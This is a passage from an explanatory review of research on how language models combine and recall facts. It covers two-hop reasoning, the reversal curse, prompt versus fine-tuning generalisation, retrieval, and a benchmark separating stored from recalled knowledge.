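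The model did get some answers right when each training document contained both facts, and when the prompt contained them. However, success with shared documents is weak evidence that the model can combine facts. If the husband's name and the wife's birthplace appear in the same text, next-token training can link them directly, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. The model would then have learned that link as a third fact and would not need to combine the other two.

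Models are better at combining facts learned in pretraining than facts learned in fine-tuning. One possible reason is that pretraining texts mention a well-known person in many contexts, including sentences that already combine two facts about that person. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that such sentences matter a lot.

### A fact may need practice as the second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world in which each entity had 20 facts. The training set stated every fact on its own and also included two-hop questions built from only some of the facts (labelled "practised" in the table). The researchers then tested the model on new combinations of facts.

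| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Only stated alone | Practised | Improves later in training |
| Practised | Only stated alone | Near chance throughout |
| Only stated alone | Only stated alone | Near chance throughout |

The model could use an unpractised fact to find the bridge entity, but not to get from the bridge entity to the answer. It had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the failure came after that.

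Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model reads an entity and a relation, its lower layers look up the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must do a lookup themselves, starting from the bridge entity, and they learn to do this only for facts that have been the second step of a training question. As evidence, the researchers found that a simple linear formula predicted the work of the upper layers almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

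They tried two remedies. Training the upper layers directly on the unpractised facts, with the model's internal representations of the entity and relation as input, substantially improved accuracy on the combinations that had failed. The other remedy was a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers twice, so that a fact stored once is available for both steps. It learned to answer all four types of question.

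Earlier two-hop experiments, like most controlled studies of this kind, trained models to predict only the answer, whereas real language models train on every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether training on every token changes the outcome. They made two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, and trained the model on all 10,000 facts plus 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first world. The main test consisted of 2,000 two-hop questions about the second world, whose facts the model had seen only one at a time.

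An ordinary eight-layer transformer and two looped designs never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly, however the researchers trained them. The looped model of Zhang and colleagues had succeeded on a similar test, which may be because its training included more two-hop examples per fact. According to Zhang and Chen, earlier looped models succeeded after training on about 7 to 13 two-hop examples for each fact, while their own models were trained on two or four.

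They then built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge entity back into a token embedding, the form in which a word enters the model. The second pass can process the bridge entity like a name in the question. One version, trained only on answers, answered 99% of the questions about the second world.

The form of the bridge entity was crucial. When the researchers passed on the raw activations instead of the token embedding, final accuracy was 3% or less, even though the first pass identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. Like the other experiment, this suggests that a model can find the bridge entity and still be unable to use it.

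Training on every token made the Baton model less reliable. Over six runs, its accuracy on the second world peaked at 78% on average, then fell to 49% by the end. During the decline it still answered all single-fact questions correctly, and in nearly all runs of this kind it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. When Zhang and Chen supplied the correct bridge entity, accuracy rose by at most 18 points, so most of the loss was in the second lookup.

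The researchers traced part of the cause to the words other than the answer in two-hop sentences. For example, many relations could follow "the mother of Ann's", but the training sentence contains only one. When they first trained the model to give all valid continuations equal probability instead, accuracy still fell, to 58%. When they also stopped training on everything in the two-hop sentences except the answers, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. They don't know how predicting the other words damages the second lookup.

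These models are tiny and the sentences follow fixed patterns, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models. The experiments do show that a model can recite a fact and still fail to use it as the second step. If large models work similarly, they are most likely to fail this way with rare facts, because few texts use those facts to build on another fact.

### Two hops with both facts in the prompt

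How a model stores facts can't explain every failure to combine them. In *Canon Layers at Scale*, Allen-Zhu gave models a test that required nothing from memory. The prompt gave three people's birth years (for example, Ann was born in 1987) and matched each of three other people to one of the first three by birth year (for example, Bob was born in the same year as Ann). The model then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

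Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. All the smaller models, and the 8-billion-parameter models of other designs, scored within five percentage points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter Transformers' advantage.

The same models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text. They could therefore read a single fact but had trouble following the link from Bob to Ann to 1987. All of them had only been pretrained, and Allen-Zhu suggests that more examples of reasoning early in training would help. Some failures with stored facts may also come from combining the facts, and these would remain even if the model recalled both perfectly.

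### Shortcuts that look like reasoning

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model joined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might work out that she was born in 1984 and that the Games were in Los Angeles that year. But it could also answer "the United States" without joining those facts, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, and because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country. To prevent such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues excluded questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

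Biran and colleagues used a different check: they removed part of the question. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it doesn't need both facts. They excluded such questions, which made up 10% to 14% of the 82,020, depending on the model. The share among correctly answered questions must have been higher, since the models got many of the questions wrong. The check detects only shortcuts that still work without the missing words, so it can't guarantee that the remaining answers involve two lookups.

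A bridge entity can also be so familiar that a model doesn't need a separate step to look it up. The phrase "the 17th US president" occurs so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a model may treat it as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday is then closer to a single-fact question.

### Larger models without thinking

Larger models are better at combining facts, but size alone has not eliminated failures. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model answered both single-fact questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. Across four types of task, this failure rate fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, though the largest model did no better than the 70-billion one. Models that could think before answering did better. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini,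 which thinks first. The difference between two DeepSeek models was smaller, with rates of 41% and 31%. Some of the remaining errors may come from strict marking, which would count a Spanish synonym as wrong.

The most demanding recent test comes from Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no CoT reasoning*. He joined unrelated facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Texts have little reason to mention Tesla and radon together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to reply immediately. These are the percentages of correct answers:

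| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5's errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge, since it answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could think first. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's thinking in the normal way, so he marked any reply with visible thinking as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden thinking greatly inflated the model's score. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

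Scores were much higher when the prompt contained all the facts. When Greenblatt supplied tables of the facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step questions. So the trouble that Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models had with two facts in the prompt is not a general limit of language models.

Recalling two independent facts and adding them was also much easier for models than using one fact to find another. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with this sort of question. One of his examples was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got this sum right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 89.0% and 85.7%. When they also had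 to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which requires another lookup, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%.

The high scores on sums go against Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion that larger models might still have difficulty operating on stored facts. Scores drop when the model must use the sum to look up another fact, which fits the experiments that locate the weakness in the second step.

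Too few layers after the first lookup may cause some of the failures, but a model can evidently do better with the layers it has. The scores in the table for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts that had the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without these meaningless extra tokens, Gemini's score on two facts fell from 60% to 46%, and Claude's from 31% to 17%. The tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but information still passes through the same number of layers on its way to the answer.

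## Why does a fact generalise better in the prompt than in the weights?

Training gives a language model a lot of practice at using text in its prompt, and that skill carries over to new text. Storing a fact in the weights mostly prepares the model for questions that resemble the training text. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through training and compared the answers.

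### The same facts in two places

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, worked with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one condition they fine-tuned it on a set of texts. In the other they left the weights alone and put the whole set in the prompt. For the largest sets they put in only an eighth, because the model did worse when the prompt was very long. They used four sets:

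| Texts | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" | Who is the director of "A Journey Through Time"? |
| 100 nonsense comparisons | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? |
| 69 syllogisms (two statements that together imply a third) | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are yomp and troff related? |
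| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | "gruds are a type of abmes" | What do abmes include? |

The last set copies the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaces the real words with nonsense. For example, "grud" means dog, "abme" means mammal, and "rony" means warm-blooded. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. The hardest questions were about held-out categories. The training texts gave only the parent category for each of these, so the model had to infer every other property.

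The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to wrong ones, which is an easier test than having it write an answer to an open question.

With the celebrity facts in the prompt, Gemini got nearly all the reversals right. Andrew Lampinen put the figure at 99% in a 2026 lecture, according to a machine-written summary, Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2026). The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a missing link from description to name.

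The gap was smaller on the other tests. On the nonsense comparisons, the prompt had a clear but smaller advantage, probably because unfamiliar words are hard to keep track of in a long prompt. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompt score on that test also dropped considerably. On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations also suggest some of the valid conclusions, but the prompt still did much better than fine-tuning.

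Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals in the set about animals and objects, so the reversal curse doesn't always hold. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, as other birds do. It can then connect eagles to birds without reversing the original sentence. An invented film director has no such connections. In the animals and objects set, the prompt still did better than fine-tuning, except on held-out categories, where it had almost no advantage.

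The prompt's advantage also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the information in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) found that the two methods generalised about equally well in models of the same size. It tested learning a task from a few examples, so it doesn't contradict the results on facts, but it is evidence against a general claim that fine-tuning generalises badly.

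### Training on inferences drawn in the prompt

If a model draws the right conclusions from texts in its prompt, researchers can save those conclusions and train on them. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding reworked versions of the texts to the training set.

Lampinen and colleagues generated the new texts in two ways. The local method took one sentence at a time and asked a model to rephrase and reverse it, with examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". The global method put the whole training set in the prompt, then a single document, and asked the model for everything it could infer from that document in light of the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original and new texts together.

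Training on saved inferences worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and often better on the invented categories. It can do better because the model has many chances to link the right statements while it writes the inferences, but only one when it answers from the prompt. The training even helped with reworded versions of facts that the original texts stated outright.

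The new texts worked better when each sentence was a separate training example than when whole documents were used. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict. Training changes the model's weights less when its prediction is more accurate, so the model learns little from the second statement. When the sentences are separate, the model has to predict each statement without seeing the other.

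A model can improve by training on conclusions drawn from texts it has already seen. The conclusions contain no new information, but a model that must answer immediately may be unable to work them out from its weights. If it has been trained on the conclusions, it doesn't need to work them out when it answers.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose which inferences to draw. The local method worked on reversals partly because its instructions contained examples of reversal. In the lecture, Lampinen compared the problem to reading a scientific paper without knowing what future research it will be relevant to. He also said that generating the inferences takes at least ten times as much compute as fine-tuning on a small set of texts, and that some of the inferences will be false.

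### Learning what no task has asked for

A later paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), gave this kind of failure a name from psychology. It starts from experiments on rats that Blodgett reported in 1929 and Tolman discussed in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

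Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly don't learn in this way. In their notation, a training example consists of an input x, a question t and the right answer f(x, t). Let x be "Plato taught Aristotle" and t be "Who did Plato teach?" There is another question t′, "Who taught Aristotle?", whose answer also follows from x. For a model that has trained on this fact only with question t, they predict:

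| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

The training loss covers only f(x, t), so training doesn't push the weights to store the fact in a form that t′ alone can retrieve. The three correct cells show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse it, but it can't retrieve the fact from its weights and reverse it at the same time.

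This extends the earlier explanation of the reversal curse to failures unrelated to word order. To demonstrate one such failure, Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's entries, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some entries out of all the messages, so the model saw those entries only in the lists.

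The model could recite those entries, and it could use them to encode a message when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, it almost always failed to encode the message. The lists and the encoded messages both put the input before the output, so the model didn't have to reverse the entries. It had learned each entry as part of a list and couldn't apply it to a different task.

The team also ran a reversal test with 1,000 entities and 20,000 facts. The training set contained every fact in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse, but the model scored close to zero when tested on reversing the other 200. In a similar experiment, Wang and Sun's transformers did learn to reverse new facts, provided each entity was a single unit. It isn't clear why the results differ, but Wang and Sun used more entities, which may have made the rule easier to learn.

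### Putting the experience back in the prompt

The remedy that Lampinen and colleagues propose also comes from the study of animals and people. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. A model's weights resemble the second system. What is missing is an episodic memory, a store of particular experiences that the model can consult later. (The biological evidence is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus impairs some kinds of latent learning but leaves others intact.)

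To test the idea, the team gave models an oracle retrieval system, which always placed at least one relevant training document in the prompt before each question, usually along with several irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on both the missing reversals and the unpractised codebook entries. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not have this effect, and neither did training on more text at each step, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant documents.

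Retrieval helped much less when models had not learned to use it. An eighth of the reversal training examples stated a fact in both directions within one document, which gave the model practice at predicting the reverse of a fact from earlier text. Without these examples, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the oracle. In a similar test with codebooks, it was about 6%.

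A version of the rats' task gave weaker results. The researchers trained artificial agents to find objects in simulated mazes. Each maze had 20 objects, but only 15 were goals during training. The agents often passed the other five but were poor at finding them on request. Retrieving earlier journeys through the maze helped significantly, although the agents remained much better at finding the 15 they had practised finding. Following a remembered route takes many correct steps, rather than the single step needed to reverse a fact.

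The oracle also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the right document. A search for "Aristotle" would easily find "Plato taught Aristotle", but many useful documents share no words with the question, and the retrieval systems used with chatbots have to find those too. The experiment therefore shows what a model could do with a perfect search, which is an upper limit for practical systems.

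### Teaching a model to search its own memory

A model that thinks before answering can put facts in its own prompt by writing down what it remembers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this with newly learned facts. The model could already think through problems in general. Its training had three stages:

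1. **New facts.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on articles about two separate sets of invented categories, with 7,140 documents for each set.
2. **Examples of useful thinking.** A second Gemini model, which had the right answers, wrote out sample thinking for ten questions about the first set. Its instructions were to recall facts about whatever it was currently thinking of, follow links from one fact to the next, and propose and check candidates if that failed. The researchers discarded samples that reached a wrong answer and fine-tuned the first model on the rest.
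3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model then practised on 974 questions, and training made the kinds of thinking that led to correct answers more likely.

The researchers used the second set of categories only in the first stage, which let them test whether the model had learned a general way of searching its memory or only how to answer questions about the first set.

They compared this model with two others, one trained on the plain texts and one on texts with added inferences. Both were also trained with reinforcement learning, so that alone couldn't explain a difference, but they answered without thinking. A fourth model had all the texts in its prompt. Each model had to list every valid answer to a question, and the score penalised both wrong and missing answers.

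On the first set, the thinking model did clearly better than augmentation on questions it could answer by joining facts, and on syllogisms it did about as well as a model with the texts in its prompt. On the second set, the thinking model did almost as well as on the first, while augmentation was no better than plain fine-tuning. Ten examples and fewer than a thousand practice questions had taught the model a method it could apply to other facts, while the added inferences had helped only with the facts they were about.

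Some reversals could also be answered through other facts in the training texts, and thinking worked well on these. Others, which Chaudhry and colleagues call strict reversals, could be answered only by turning the original statement around. On strict reversals in the first set, augmentation did better than thinking, probably because the added texts contained the test questions themselves. In the second set, where that couldn't happen, thinking did better than augmentation but far worse than having the fact in the prompt.

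### Guessing a name and checking it

Chaudhry and colleagues tested a model on 30 invented celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions in training. These celebrities allow only strict reversals. Plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The thinking model sometimes succeeded, and more often with more attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low. It did much better with the texts in its prompt.

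In one successful answer, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It did this without reversing anything, by going through names and recalling the description that went with each. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and rejected both. After more than 20 names it came to Dominic Mullins, recalled that he was the diver, and gave his name.

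This strategy is called generate-and-verify. Each check goes from a name to a description, the direction the model trained on. The model writes out the search through candidates that Bayes' rule requires, except that it looks for one match instead of weighing every candidate. The search is feasible here because there are only 120 invented people.

The strategy can fail at either step. The model must generate the right name before it can check it, and a model that has only seen a name at the start of a sentence has had little training in producing it. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added training examples that asked for a random name from the set, with no description, which gave their thinking model more help with this step than an ordinary fine-tuned model would get.

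The checking step fails when the model gets a description wrong. It may reject the right person, or it may attach the diver's description to somebody else, then stop and give that person's name. Even in the successful answer, the model makes apparent mistakes. It names both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley as the author of the "Celestial Detective" mysteries, and credits two different archaeologists with unearthing the city of Zanaris.

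Part of this unreliability may come from the second stage of training. The sample thinking was meant to include confident mistakes followed by corrections, so that the model would learn to catch its own errors. It may have learned to make the mistakes more readily than to correct them, though Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test this. Recognising a fact may also be a separate ability from recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the two emerge at different points in training, in the same order across several model families.

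### Why the prompt has the advantage

Next-token training directly rewards a model for using its prompt well. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that a model can learn to learn from its prompt whenever earlier text helps to predict later text. This happens constantly in ordinary writing. For example, an article may say that Plato taught Aristotle and later mention Aristotle's teacher. A model that can reverse the first statement will predict the second better, and it can use the same skill with any names.

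The oracle experiments support this explanation, since retrieval helped very little when the training documents gave no such practice. The explanation would also account for the weaker results of the small Gemini model, which may have learned the skill less well. But it doesn't explain why facts in the weights are so hard to use.

Models trained from scratch fail in the same way as fine-tuned ones, so the main reason can't be that fine-tuning is too brief for the model to absorb new facts properly. Chaudhry and colleagues blame the combination of transformer design and next-token training, which they believe produces a rigid memory from which a fact can be retrieved only with the right cue. The codebook results fit this description.

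A third explanation is that the model has stored the fact but hasn't learned how to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated storage from retrieval by training two small models in two stages. In the first stage, one model was trained on facts about invented countries written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both models learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

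Both models could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all the new countries. Neither had seen the list form "- Capital of X:" in training. When prompted with it, the first model was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Training the first model on the new facts for four times as long made no difference.

The first stage didn't have to be about true capitals. The model later completed 90% of the list entries about capitals when the first stage consisted of facts about currencies, and 64% when it gave only wrong capitals. So the models had learned how to respond to a kind of prompt, and could apply this to facts they learned later. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning on some subjects taught a model a new way to access facts it already had about other subjects.

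Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the model's activations just before the answer. When they copied the activations from "The capital of X is" into the model as it processed the list entry, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%, so the model had already stored the fact. In another experiment, they shifted these activations only while the model was learning the new facts. Afterwards, without shifting them again, they found that the model completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after normal training.

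This is strong evidence that some failures are failures of retrieval, but it doesn't explain the reversal curse. Every prompt tested recall of the capital from the country, the same direction as the training statements. Practice also helped only when the new prompt resembled a familiar one. Even the model trained on five forms completed "X's capital is" correctly just 16.5% of the time. Practice with reverse questions wasn't enough either. In the *Latent learning* experiment, training on 19,800 reversed facts didn't make the other 200 retrievable, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models also failed after training on reverse questions about 50,000 people.

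The size of the gap in ordinary use is uncertain because nearly all of these experiments used small sets of invented facts. Tests on isolated facts probably understate how well knowledge in the weights generalises. In *Latent learning*, a model without retrieval handled reversals fairly well when the entities shared many properties with similar ones, and such overlaps are common in real knowledge. They can also mislead a model, for example by suggesting that penguins fly because most birds do. Nonsense words, on the other hand, understate how well facts in the prompt generalise, as the celebrity experiment showed. Both Google DeepMind studies that compared the prompt with fine-tuning on invented facts also used only Gemini models, and the test of thinking on celebrities had only 30 names.

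## Is the knowledge missing, or stored and not reached?

When the leading models of late 2025 failed on facts from Wikipedia, they had usually stored the fact, because they could complete the original passage even though they couldn't answer every question about the fact. Whether this also explains failures on reverse questions is much less clear, because a model may store a fact in only one direction.

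The main evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or stored it but can't recall it (a lost key), so the paper tests storage and recall separately for each fact. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

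### One fact, six tests

Each fact in the WikiProfile benchmark links two items in a Wikipedia article. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded it. The band comes first in the article, so a direct question asks for Paterson and a reverse question asks for the band.

Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model gets the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it gets almost the same text and is then asked who the bassist is.

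Four questions, asked without the article's text, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday wording. The other two ask which band Paterson formed with them, once in each wording.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

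g(q) = c_q / (c_q + i_q)

where c_q and i_q are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count. With E_f for the two encoding tasks about fact f, and Q_f for the four questions, the definitions are:

f is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f

f is known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f

Suppose a model gets these (invented) results without thinking:

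| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Answer after reading the article's text | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct question, close wording | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Direct question, everyday wording | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Reverse question, close wording | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |

The fact counts as encoded but not known, because the model usually fails the reverse questions. The researchers then repeat the four questions with thinking switched on. If all four grades now exceed 0.5, the fact counts as "recall with thinking". The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because a model could use it to work out an answer it hasn't stored.

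These are the five possible profiles of a fact:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

### What 13 models had stored

The benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, including four multiple-choice versions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on these questions, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller models with public weights.

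| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

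GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts (25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5). With thinking, models trained to think recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts than GPT-5, and without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalled more facts than either. GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.1 only with thinking turned on, which is how OpenAI meant it to be used.

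Recall improved with size in the Gemma models, with direct recall rising from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly adds storage and doesn't necessarily improve recall, because recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32% of all facts. But the larger model had stored far more facts that it could fail to recall, so more failures don't mean that recall got no better.

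The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on models released in the second half of 2026.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia articles. Page views are a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training texts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular articles and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular articles and 63.3% of those from unpopular ones.

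Earlier researchers mostly thought that models got rare facts wrong because their capacity was limited. Calderon and colleagues argue that large models have stored most of these facts but have trouble recalling them. They are right in absolute numbers. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode five or six, and it couldn't directly recall about 35 that it had encoded.

Rarity matters for storage. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%), but once stored, they were only 2.4 times as likely to be out of reach (36.7% against 15.4%). The gap in storage is only 5 percentage points because the model had stored nearly everything in the test. Even the rare facts were on Wikipedia, which companies are likely to include in their training texts. A fact that appears on one obscure web page may well not be stored at all.

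Thinking improved recall more for rare facts (20.1 points) than for popular ones (11.3 points). It brought Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts to about 83%, close to its recall of popular facts without thinking.

### How large is the reversal gap now?

Frontier models still do worse on reverse questions, but the gap is much smaller than the early experiments might suggest. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do worse in reverse. Thinking raised GPT-5's results by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2.

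GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and all four questions, direct and reverse, for 64.6%. So it could reverse about 78% of the facts it could state directly. In 2023, GPT-4 named the celebrity child for 33% of the parents it had been able to name.

The difference between 33% and 78% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different facts. Texts about a celebrity's mother mostly give the two names in the same order, whereas many of the Wikipedia facts probably appear on the web in both orders. GPT-5 may have learned the reversed versions directly from the web.

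The benchmark's reverse questions also contain extra clues. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question writer (Gemini 2.5 Pro) had to include the director's name and ask which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. A model could answer from the name alone, without using the fact about the festival. A stricter test would probably show a larger gap. When Chaudhry and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people in only one order, reversing them remained hard even with thinking.

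Some failures on reverse questions may have nothing to do with direction. GPT-5's scores imply that it passed the reverse questions but failed a direct one for about 9% of encoded facts, so a model can be unreliable about a fact whichever way the question is asked.

### Does recognising the answer show that the reverse is stored?

Calderon and colleagues also had the models answer each question by choosing from four possible answers. In this format, nine models found reverse questions easier than direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that a model with no link from B to A should fail in any format. On their account, the models have learned the association in both directions, and the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

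The multiple-choice results don't establish this. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson offers four answers: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has stored only the forward direction can recall the bassist of each band and choose the one whose bassist is Paterson. This is the search that Bayes' rule describes, but over four candidates instead of every band the model has heard of. In this example there are only three, because the question mentions Friends Again as the other founders' former band.

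Lin and colleagues' experiment with invented people supports this explanation. Their models often chose the right name when the training facts put the name first, but did no better than guessing when the description came first. A link that worked in both directions should have helped in both cases. They saw the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so it isn't limited to very small models.

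The encoding test can't settle whether the knowledge is missing, because it runs only in the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues made no reverse version because the answer, frequently the title, often appears in the article's text. So if GPT-5 has "encoded" the fact about Love and Money but fails the reverse question, the test shows only that it has stored the link from the band to the bassist, and the link from the bassist to the band may be missing. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that the two directions are stored as separate entries, even in models that could answer both ways.

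The same doubt applies when a model succeeds by thinking before it answers. It can list some bands and check each one in the forward direction, as Chaudhry and colleagues' model did with invented celebrities.

### An easy test of storage and a hard test of knowing

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. This difference in scoring can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

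In practice, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, so its successes aren't independent. This makes the artificial gap smaller but probably doesn't remove it.

GPT-5's results on direct questions allow a fairer comparison, because the encoding tasks run in the same direction. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of encoded facts, compared with 35% when all four questions are counted. The recall gap is therefore still substantial in the direction of the article, but about half as large as the 35% figure suggests.

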